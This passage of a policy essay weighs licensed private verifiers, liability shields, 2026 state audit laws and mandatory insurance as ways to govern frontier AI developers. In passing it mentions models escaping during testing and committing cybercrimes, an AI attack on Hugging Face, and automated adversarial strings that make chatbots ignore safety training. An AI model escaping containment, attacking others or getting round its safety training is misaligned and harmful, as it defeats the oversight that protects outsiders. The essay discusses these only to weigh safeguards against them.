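Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would license private bodies to write standards and certify the developers who join. In return for meeting the standards, certified developers would get a safe harbor, meaning legal protection from some liability. It would protect them from tort claims, the lawsuits in which victims seek damages, when a customer's misuse of the model caused the harm. If a criminal used a certified model to write malicious software that shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer.

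Licensed private verifiers appeal to developers because they offer legal certainty. American courts have barely begun to decide when an AI company is liable for what its customers do, and a company may accept a good deal of inspection to avoid leaving that question to a jury. Legislators may also favor the system because they don't have to force anyone to join. Government keeps some control because it can revoke the license of a verifier that overlooks violations.

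California came close to adopting this design. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the successive versions of the bill, which show the legal protection for certified developers being weakened and then removed. In the first version to address AI, the attorney general would have approved private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. Certification was an "affirmative defense", so a developer that proved its model was certified could defeat a claim for injury or property damage. The next version replaced this with a "rebuttable presumption", meaning that courts would assume a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Later amendments deleted the presumption as well.

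Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026, together with a companion law on AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The signed version no longer includes a liability shield. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer can present a good audit, but the court decides how much weight to give it.

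When certification is voluntary, a developer's decision to join depends heavily on how much liability protection it offers. Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million a year in damages for customers' misuse, and certification costs $25 million a year, including the required precautions. A complete defense saves $40 million, so the developer joins. A presumption that defeats half of the claims saves $20 million, so the developer stays out. If the audit serves only as evidence and defeats one claim in ten, it saves $4 million. California's law will therefore need another way to attract developers, such as customers or insurers who insist on an audit.

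### What a shield rewards

A safe harbor encourages a developer to do only what earns the protection. Suppose a certified developer discovers a danger that its certifier's standard does not mention, and could spend $2 million to prevent an expected $10 million of harm from misuse. If it were liable for that harm, it would spend the money. Under the safe harbor, it has no financial reason to do so, except perhaps to avoid some embarrassment. This matters more in AI than in an older industry, because standards are immature and new dangers appear within months.

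Defenders of the shield can answer that a private certifier can update its standard much faster than the courts can, and can withdraw a certificate from a developer that ignores a new danger. Ball would also deny protection to reckless developers. And a good standard can require things that lawsuits seldom encourage, such as sharing information about near misses.

These answers help, but the liability shield still poses a dilemma. If courts would often hold developers liable for misuse, developers will accept strict inspection to get the shield. But the shield then removes a strong reason to take care, and victims bear losses for which developers would have paid. If courts would rarely hold developers liable, the shield does little damage, but few developers will do much to earn it. The trade makes sense only if the certifier's standard prevents more harm than the threat of liability would,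 and nobody has yet measured either effect.

A liability shield is also least attractive for the worst disasters. A company with $100 billion that causes $500 billion of damage is judgment-proof for the other $400 billion, so it gains nothing from being excused from paying that part. Ball's shield also covers only misuse by customers. OpenAI's own systems attacked Hugging Face, so the shield would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit by Hugging Face. It is good that OpenAI would remain liable, but the reward for certification is then unrelated to preventing accidents of that kind. A certifier could still require precautions against them, but each added requirement makes certification less attractive to a developer that is free to refuse it.

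### One self-regulatory body

Competing certifiers might be lenient to attract clients. One way to prevent this is to have a single body, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by fees and fines from its members. Most firms that deal in securities with the public have to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals from its decisions.

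A single membership organization for AI developers would have some clear advantages over a regulatory market. Developers could not choose an easier regulator. Expulsion would be a severe penalty if the law allowed only members to release frontier models. Scarce experts could also work together in one organization instead of being spread across several small ones that each have to learn the same lessons.

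A monopoly, however, has less reason to invent better tests, and Hadfield and Clark wanted a market mainly to encourage such invention. They also distinguish their scheme sharply from self-regulation. In a regulatory market the government decides what outcomes the rules must achieve, while they think self-regulation leaves most of the power with commercial companies that have a conflict of interest. FINRA falls between the two, because the industry's own body writes the rules but a public commission has to approve them.

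Stockbrokers and AI developers may differ most in number. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, has more than 3,000 member firms, and few of them could threaten its budget by leaving. An AI body with six members would depend on each for about a sixth of its fees, or more from the largest. Its members would also be fierce rivals who might use safety rules to slow one another down. A self-regulatory body for frontier AI would therefore need strong public supervision from the start, including some directors whom the developers cannot choose.

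### What legislatures have enacted

Five state measures from 2026 borrow parts of these designs. The table sets them beside Hadfield and Clark's original proposal.

| Scheme | Who approves verifiers | Who chooses and pays | Is use mandatory? | What follows a failed audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets (proposal) | Government, by license | Developer | Yes | Fines or new requirements from the private regulator |
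| California, SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Developer may do both | No | No set penalty; a court may consider the audit in a lawsuit |
| California, AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors register with the same agency | Client | No, but only registered auditors may do covered audits from 2029 | The client gets a list of faults and possible remedies |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nobody; the law sets conditions | Developer | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | A redacted report becomes public; the attorney general may sue over violations |
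| Connecticut pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | Developer decides whether to join | No | No seal, and no help from it in court |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Undecided | Undecided | No; the law orders a study | Undecided |

A regulatory market must both license verifiers and require developers to use them. California enacted only an approval process for verifiers, while Illinois enacted only the requirement for developers.

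California's SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide which organizations may call themselves independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must consider each applicant's expertise, methods and independence. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that has conflicts of interest, misleads the state or is careless with security.

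Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency does not have to set outcomes. Working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, advise on standards. The law thus leaves unresolved much of the democratic deficit that worried Hadfield and Clark. It also states that nobody has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, likewise calls the framework voluntary.

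The companion law governs a wider group of auditors. From 2029, auditors must join a public register before they can sell a "covered" AI audit, which examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applicants must describe their services and methods, but the state does not examine their competence before registering them. Registered auditors may not audit their own work or negotiate a job with a client during an audit. The final law dropped a rule that would have barred them from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, after a warning and a chance to fix the problem.

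The auditor gives its report to the developer that commissioned it. The law doesn't require the developer to publish the report or send it to the state, so a developer that dislikes the result can keep it private. A developer might still want the audit, to find faults before a regulator or a plaintiff does, but the public would learn mostly about the audits that went well.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the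 report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements. The most important, as in California, is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer writes the framework, which must cover certain topics, including how the company tests for catastrophic risks and manages models that it uses only internally. The law does not set a maximum level of risk or require the auditor to test a model. A company that follows a modest framework could therefore get a better report than one that promises more and falls slightly short.

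Auditors will at least see more than the state does. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), they can demand all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make them read on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The attorney general, who can punish violations, gets only a redacted report from the developer and so may not see the passages that describe them.

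The penalties are also small. Under the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer that skips its audit faces the same maximum fines as in New York, $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A thorough audit could cost more than the first fine, since ten specialists at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year. A frontier developer would probably still pay for the audit to avoid bad publicity. The text sets no fine for a bad audit in itself, so the attorney general would have to bring a case over the underlying failure, such as violating the framework or misleading the public.

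Finding auditors may be difficult as well. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage, because accounting and compliance firms may know little about frontier AI, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. California's approval process could eventually help, since an Illinois developer could hire an IVO that California had approved. But Illinois starts requiring audits on the same day California's agency is due to finish its criteria, and California's register of auditors opens a year later.

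Connecticut enacted a broad AI law on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law*. Under *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), a pilot program takes effect in July 2027, and verifiers will assess whether AI models follow best practices for reducing risk and preventing harm. The consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, and a university institute will evaluate the results, according to a legislative analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). This evaluation is a sensible feature that the California and Illinois laws lack.

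A second Connecticut bill includes a similar pilot. According to Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, a company that passes gets a seal of approval and "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, which is weaker than Ball's safe harbor. Hadfield praised the bill in Fathom's press release for turning the idea into "a working framework", but it lacks the obligation to buy verification that creates a market in her own scheme. Without it, five verifiers may find too little work to justify investing in new tests, and a disappointing pilot would then be little evidence of how a compulsory scheme might perform.

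Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license verifiers. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition, which supports these audits, considers the Washington suburbs a good location for new verification firms.

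A federal law could change these arrangements. Illinois allows a developer to comply with an equivalent federal regime instead of the state's own, but only if that regime also requires independent audits. California's and New York's laws have no such condition. According to Latham & Watkins, President Trump's June 2026 executive order created a voluntary government review of new frontier models. A voluntary review would not meet Illinois's condition.

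### What automation could add

Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to do much of their work with software called regulatory technology. There is a precedent in banking, where governments demanded far more reports and stress tests after the 2008 financial crisis, and private vendors sold banks programs that automated the work. In 2014 the chief economist of the Bank of England described his dream of a wall of screens that tracked the world's flow of money in close to real time. An AI regulator could similarly connect to a developer's systems, sample what its models do, and attack new versions automatically. Researchers have already automated one such attack by training models to find seemingly meaningless strings of characters that make a chatbot ignore its safety training.

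The main benefit of licensed private verifiers is a higher chance of detecting violations. Suppose a developer switches off a required safeguard for 30 days. An inspector who makes one surprise visit a year has about an 8 percent chance of arriving during that time. Software that checks weekly would run four checks. If each has a 20 percent chance of detecting the problem, the chance that at least one does is 59 percent, and daily checks would almost certainly catch it. This assumes that the checks are independent, but software with a blind spot will miss the same violation every day, so occasional visits from a human inspector remain useful.

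Automation also makes compliance cheaper, which matters most to small companies. If a program collects the evidence during ordinary work, a developer does not need a department to prepare for each audit. Automated collection also keeps the verifier's findings up to date.

A developer can repeat an inexpensive test until its model passes. China, for example, requires a model to refuse 95 percent of dangerous questions. If the test used 500 questions drawn at random, a model with a true refusal rate of 94 percent would pass about one time in five by luck. A developer that took the test five times, with fresh questions each time, would have about a two-thirds chance of passing at least once. A verifier therefore has to record every attempt, and the developer should not be able to choose which ones count.

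Continuous monitoring also produces false alarms. If a developer's AI agents take 10 million actions a day and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, people have to review 10,000 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, that is work for more than 100 full-time reviewers. Other AI systems can sort the alerts first, but someone then has to check whether the sorting is accurate.

Software is best at checking rules that are already precise, such as whether a required test took place or a safeguard is switched on. It helps much less in deciding whether the test was the right one, so the technical deficit remains. Automation also doesn't favor private enforcers as such, because a public agency could buy the same monitoring software and, unlike a vendor, could order a developer to connect it.

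## The case for insurers

A licensed verifier that approves a dangerous model may lose its license, but somebody else pays for the damage. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants whoever judges the risk to lose money when the judgment is wrong. In July, he proposed in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) that frontier developers be required to carry liability insurance. An insurer that charges a risky developer too little will lose money on claims, and one that charges too much will lose the client to a competitor. Weil expects this pressure to make insurers judge risk more accurately than a verifier the developer picks and pays.

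An insurer could employ the same specialists that a verifier would, or hire an independent evaluator such as METR. METR could run the same tests it runs now, but for a client that loses money if METR is wrong.

The developer would get no safe harbor in exchange and would stay liable for the harm it causes. The scheme depends on that liability, because if courts rarely made developers pay, insurers would expect few claims and have little reason to demand precautions. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) make this point against a suggestion that insurance alone could make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause.

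### How an insurer would enforce

An insurer's most obvious way to influence a developer is through the premium. Suppose a developer must carry $2 billion of cover, and its insurer puts the chance of a total loss at 1 percent a year. The expected loss is $20 million a year, and the premium will be somewhat higher to include the insurer's costs and profit. The developer could halve the risk by spending $6 million a year on better containment of models under test. If the insurer then cuts the annual premium by $10 million, the developer saves $4 million a year overall. If the insurer cannot tell good containment from bad, the premium stays the same and gives the developer no reason to spend the money.

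Weil thinks insurers can base premiums on what they can observe before any loss: how much computing power went into a model, how it did on capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer has deployed it. They would charge more where the risk is unclear, which he describes as a tax on opacity. A developer that now shows evaluators as little as possible would have a financial reason to show them more.

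Insurers can also leave part of the risk with the developer. A deductible makes the developer pay the first part of any loss, and an exclusion removes a kind of loss from the policy. Both can encourage the developer to take care, as long as it has the money to pay its share. But insurers also use exclusions to avoid risks they do not understand, so a law that requires insurance has to specify what a policy may exclude.

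An insurer can require precautions as a condition of coverage. Many cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking and data breaches, require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. An AI insurer could require defenses against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. The contract could also give the insurer the right to inspect the insured company, and the insurer would have reason to keep checking while the policy runs because its own money stays at risk.

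These demands would have more force if the law required developers to be insured, because cancelling a developer's policy would then come close to revoking its license. The developer could look for a less strict insurer, but that insurer would have to pay for the developer's accidents.

Policies would last a year and cover the developer as a whole, so the insurer would not need a new contract for every model. Some changes would require a new assessment mid-year. Weil's examples are a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights, and capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated. Requiring an assessment for new training runs would cover models still in development, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

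### What the state would still do

The government would set the minimum amount of cover for different circumstances and check that insurers were solvent and treated customers properly. Weil argues that neither task requires officials to judge which models are safe. He also thinks Congress could create this system by amending the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

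This probably understates how much officials would need to know. Choosing between a minimum of $500 million and one of $20 billion requires some idea of how much harm a developer could do. Checking solvency is also hard when the losses are hypothetical. An insurer that expects a $2 billion loss once in 1,000 years will hold much less in reserve than one that expects it once in 50, and a regulator without its own estimate cannot tell whether either could pay. Overseeing a few insurers is still less work than testing every model, but the state would also have to find and punish developers that go without insurance.

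### Moral hazard

A developer that expects its insurer to pay for accidents has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurance reduces harm despite this problem. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for AI agents, though he says the company did not fund the article. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist disclose that Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, sits on METR's board and that Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, used to work at Anthropic.

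Trout's test is whether an insurer restores more care than moral hazard removes. Suppose it would be best for society if a developer spent $100 million a year on safety, the point at which another dollar would prevent exactly a dollar of harm. Competition and overconfidence lead it to spend only $60 million, and once insured, it cuts this to $45 million. If the insurer's prices and conditions then raise spending to $80 million, insurance has made the public safer. If they raise it only to $55 million, the public is worse off than without insurance, even though the insurer has increased safety spending by $10 million.

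The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers seldom do better than the $55 million outcome. In their view, deductibles, inspections and conditions of cover mostly limit the carelessness that insurance itself creates. They also argue that an insurer may lose a client after paying to discover a better precaution and teaching the client to use it. The client is then safer to insure, and a competitor that spent nothing on the research can charge less.

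Trout accepts that this happens but replies that it depends on the market. A single insurer for the whole industry would keep the benefit of its research. He notes that even the skeptics agree that specialized insurers can be good at reducing losses.

Trout also thinks insurers have the most to contribute where developers have the weakest reasons to be careful. If a chatbot gives customers bad advice, its maker loses business, so an insurer can add little. Developers have less reason to prevent rare accidents that do more than $100 million of damage to outsiders, so insurers can add more there. One of his examples was a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within a year.

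Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution has sometimes made companies more careless or improved matters only slightly. Insurance against large accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm.

### Why developers may take too little care

Trout gives several reasons to think frontier developers neglect catastrophic risks. They are racing for a market that their leaders expect to be enormous, and some of those leaders believe the winner may decide the future of humanity. Developers win customers by making models more reliable, but not by preventing a disaster that may never happen. Safety research also helps rivals who did not pay for it, so each company has a reason to leave it to the others.

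AI companies also share a reputation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the whole American nuclear industry suffered. A careless AI developer could impose much of the cost of an accident on its competitors in the same way. The company that builds most aggressively may also be the one that most underestimates the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize.

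As evidence of neglect, Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the question listed biased AI among its examples, which he takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not show how much a company should spend on safety.

Trout was surprised to find that being judgment-proof matters less than he and Weil had assumed in earlier work. He estimates that private insurers could offer one company at most about $20 billion in coverage. Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that much without insurance, although some startups could not. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash for accidents.

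But if so, a premium may not change their behavior much either. At 10 percent of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, according to an estimate Trout cites, so the premium would have added less than 4 percent to that. The policy's conditions and the threat of losing cover would probably matter more than the price.

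### Boilers, wiring and cars

Supporters of insurance often cite history. Weil says insurers built the inspection system that made steam boilers safer, and long made aviation cover depend on the aircraft's condition and the pilot's qualifications. In 1894, fire insurers backed a laboratory, the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, because they needed to know which electrical equipment was likely to cause building fires. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark now appears on billions of products. Weil doesn't estimate how many explosions or fires these measures prevented, so the examples are better evidence that insurers will pay for honest inspection than that inspection saved many lives.

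Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil thinks the arrangement still works because a toaster mostly endangers the people who buy it, so manufacturers want a mark that buyers trust. On his account, a tester stays careful if either the client paying for a test or the client's customers would suffer from a bad test. A frontier developer's verifier lacks both safeguards when the likely victims are outsiders.

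Fire insurers also had advantages that AI insurers lack. Fires are common enough to reveal which wiring is dangerous, and owners usually want to keep their buildings standing anyway. Legal backing also helped. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. The association writes model safety codes, which state and local governments adopt as law.

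The record on cars is mixed. American insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes, and it tested them long before the federal safety agency did. Insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. According to a study Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer. But he also cites a 2004 study of traffic deaths that found strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard.

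### Nuclear pools and the Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely. Both have few companies, rare accidents, and potential losses larger than any one company could pay. At first, nobody would insure a nuclear plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led private insurers to form pools and price coverage for accidents that had never happened. One of these insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants regularly, and it adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find.

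The accident at Three Mile Island happened even though American Nuclear Insurers was covering the operators. Trout acknowledges that it is hard to know how many accidents the insurer prevented.

The operators then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, meaning an insurer owned by its policyholders. An operator must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the institute's inspections affect the premium. Trout regards this arrangement as unusually successful self-regulation and as evidence that mutuals prevent losses better than insurers with outside shareholders.

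It is unclear how much credit insurance deserves. The institute relies mainly on peer pressure, backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to revoke a plant's license. The institute once got a plant owner's top executives fired by passing damaging information to the commission. The mutual also mainly covers the operators' own plants, which they already want to protect, whereas an AI insurer would cover harm to strangers. The nuclear record therefore supports using specialized insurers to help a strong public regulator more than to replace one.

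### A mutual for catastrophes

Trout warns against simply making every AI company buy insurance. If the law required about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, insurers would compete for many small policies, exclude catastrophes wherever they could, and learn about the risk only as claims came in. The largest companies would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent and have no more reason to challenge it than any other part of the company does.

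He would instead require only the few leading developers to carry insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high credit rating, and captive insurers, which are owned by the companies they insure, would not count. The policies could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

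The ordinary insurance market would probably not supply this cover. Insurers told Trout that a few large firms might offer a few hundred million dollars of it, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail to supply cover much above $500 million, and wants to use that failure to push developers into forming a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies form a joint pool, which would charge more than the mutual.

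A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. It could also pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone. If six developers owned equal shares and one caused a $2 billion loss, the other five would bear about $1.7 billion of it, so they would have a strong reason to watch one another.

The mutual's members would also have reasons to go easy on one another, since a rule that delays one member's release may delay the others' next year. As rivals, they may also refuse to show each other their unreleased models. Trout relies partly on the credit-rating requirement to stop members from pressing the mutual to underprice the risk. A rating agency can check the mutual's capital, but it would need to understand AI to judge how much capital the mutual needs.

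The case for insurers also depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it fell short of reasonable care, which courts often judge by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covers the whole industry might then save money by keeping standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it was careful. Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have health or other insurance, so broad strict liability would pay for the same injuries twice and raise prices. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes would reduce these costs.

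### What happened with cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, consider cyber insurance the closest precedent, and a discouraging one. Daniel Schwarcz is the same skeptic who wrote with Abraham, and Josephine Wolff studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the cyber insurance market. It hoped insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked, give discounts to companies that used them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than any agency could write rules.

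The market grew, but insurers mostly failed to reward good security. They sent customers long questionnaires, which could show whether a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Most then set premiums by revenue and industry. They were like the insurer in the earlier example that cannot tell good containment from bad. Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

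Competition made careful inspection harder, because a customer that disliked intrusive questions could buy from another insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that insurers sometimes kept themselves ignorant, because the lawyers they supplied after a breach did not always want a record of which defenses had been in place. Victims might use such a record in court. Avoiding it reduced what insurers had to pay, but lost information that could have prevented the next breach.

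Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do no better. Companies have little reason to report their AI failures, the technology changes quickly, and experts disagree on which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff recommend that governments require incident reports, audits and tests now. The United States did not pass a broad law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure until 2022, a decade after the government's meeting on insurance.

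Others judge insurers' record more favorably. In *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, Woods agrees that the market favored insurers with low standards for two decades, but argues that ransomware ended this and made room for insurers who can price the risk and push clients toward better security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that even crude premiums have some use. A developer that pays more as it deploys its models more widely may slow down, although the premium does not make any given deployment safer.

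The strongest reason to expect Trout's scheme to work better is the size of the policies. At the usual rates, a cyber policy with a $10 million limit brings in $5,000 to $50,000 a year in premiums, which is too little to pay for a serious inspection. A $2 billion policy would bring in $40 million even at a 2 percent rate, and twenty specialists at $250,000 each would cost only $5 million. An insurer of frontier developers could therefore pay for inspections instead of relying on questionnaires. It would still have to know which precautions to demand, but Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that a public regulator faces the same problem.

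### What insurers sell in late 2026

For now, insurers are moving away from covering AI. More than 60 property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from policies they sell to businesses, according to CSIS. In April, The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, wrote in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients had not checked their cover. Many other policies do not mention AI, so Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, expects disputes over claims.

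A few insurers have started to cover AI explicitly. CFC, a specialist insurer, added AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool itself and insures the tool's performance, and Beazley asks customers how they manage AI before covering them. These are the kinds of checks Weil has in mind, but CSIS reports that the specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

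Frontier developers need far more cover. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

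| What the money is for | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Largest specialist AI policies | $25 million to $50 million | CSIS |
| OpenAI's reported cover | About $300 million | CSIS |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | CSIS |
| Cover per developer under the narrow mandate | $2 billion or more | Trout |
| Most that private insurers could offer one company | About $20 billion | Trout |
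| Spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers | About $1.1 trillion | Trout |
| Cost of COVID-19 to the United States | About $16 trillion | Weil |

CSIS traces much of the problem to a lack of information. Insurers often cannot see which models a customer uses, for what purpose, or whether its stated safeguards exist. A fault in one popular model could also hit thousands of customers at once, so insurers cannot spread the risk in the usual way. CSIS calls insurance the most important regulator of AI use in the United States, but says it currently regulates "by withdrawal". An exclusion may persuade a hospital not to use a chatbot, but the chatbot's maker does not learn from it what to fix.

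CSIS wants the federal government to collect reports of AI incidents and wants governments to license independent verifiers, so that insurers have information to base their prices on. If insurers do need verifiers for this, they cannot simply replace them, but they could hire them. That would keep Weil's central idea that whoever pays for the test should lose money if it is wrong.

### Losses too large for insurers

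Weil does not expect premiums to reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer that could never pay for a catastrophe has little more at stake than an auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep some public oversight of the most extreme risks.

He would also spread large losses among the developers. Suppose an accident causes $14 billion of damage and the responsible company's insurance pays $2 billion. If six developers split the rest equally, each would owe $2 billion, so each would have a reason to care about its rivals' precautions. The Price-Anderson Act has included such an arrangement since 1975. If an accident at any American reactor causes more damage than the first layer of insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country must contribute.

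The nuclear industry's experience suggests that this may not be enough. Trout points out that operators did not create a mutual or an effective body to police one another until after Three Mile Island, four years later. Companies can easily ignore a bill they would face only after a disaster, which is one reason he wants AI developers to pay premiums in advance.

Governments can cover losses beyond that. Affordable terrorism insurance became scarce after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Under the act, the government shares extreme losses up to a total of $100 billion a year. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI, with layers like those of Price-Anderson.

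A free backstop would bring back moral hazard, with taxpayers bearing the loss. Trout cites the American fund for oil spills as an example of bad design. It gets most of its money from a fixed tax per barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. He suggests that the government charge AI developers according to their risk. To do that, it would need to estimate the probability of the disasters that private insurers find hardest to price.

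Weil's last argument is that precautions against ordinary losses also make catastrophes less likely. Better containment would have helped prevent the attack on Hugging Face and would also help against a far more dangerous model. The argument seems right for security, containment and monitoring. It is less convincing for research on controlling future systems much more capable than today's, because an insurer gains little from work that will not reduce claims on the models its customers already have.

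## Whether private enforcers would do enough

An insurer will pay for inspections as long as they save more in claims than they cost, and a developer will buy audits as long as they protect its own business. Neither has much reason to keep spending until outsiders are as safe as those outsiders want to be. Economists have debated how much private enforcers would do since the 1970s, usually using burglars or price-fixing companies as examples, and they first worried that private enforcers would do too much.

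### Giving the enforcer the fine

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed letting any private firm investigate violations of the law and prosecute the violators. The firm would keep the whole fine if it won and pay the defendant's legal costs if it lost.

The main aim of letting enforcers keep the fines they collect was to prevent bribery. Suppose a government inspector on a salary of $250,000 discovers that a developer skipped its safety tests, and the fine is $50 million. The inspector earns nothing extra by reporting it, so a bribe of $1 million would leave both the inspector and the developer better off. If the inspector could keep the $50 million fine, they would have no reason to accept a smaller bribe.

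Private enforcement has a long history. England had no public prosecutors for most serious crimes until the late nineteenth century, and private informers prosecuted many minor offenses for a share of the fine. Private parties still do most of the enforcing in contract and accident law, while the state supplies little more than the courts. Applied to AI, the proposal would create specialist firms that search for violations by developers and earn their income from the fines.

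### Why they might do too much

In *The Private Enforcement of Law*, Landes and Posner (1974) replied that such firms would spend too much on catching violators. Their argument starts from how a sensible government sets fines. Catching violators is expensive, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. If a violation does $5 million of harm, the government could catch every violator and fine each $5 million, or catch one in ten and fine each $50 million. Both policies deter equally, but the second takes far fewer inspectors.

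The government set the fine high so that it could hire fewer inspectors, but a private firm that stands to collect $50 million will hire more. Competition makes this worse, because each firm ignores that its own work deters violators and so leaves fewer for its rivals to catch. Landes and Posner compare the firms to fishing boats on a lake that nobody owns. In their model, a monopolist would take this effect into account and enforce less, so monopoly does less harm than competition, though it still produces too much enforcement.

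They also valued a public agency's freedom to ignore some violations. Legislatures usually forbid more than they mean to, since nobody can write a rule that fits every case. An official can overlook an incident report that misses New York's 72-hour deadline by an hour, but a firm that earns its money from fines would pursue it as eagerly as a skipped weapons test if the fine were the same.

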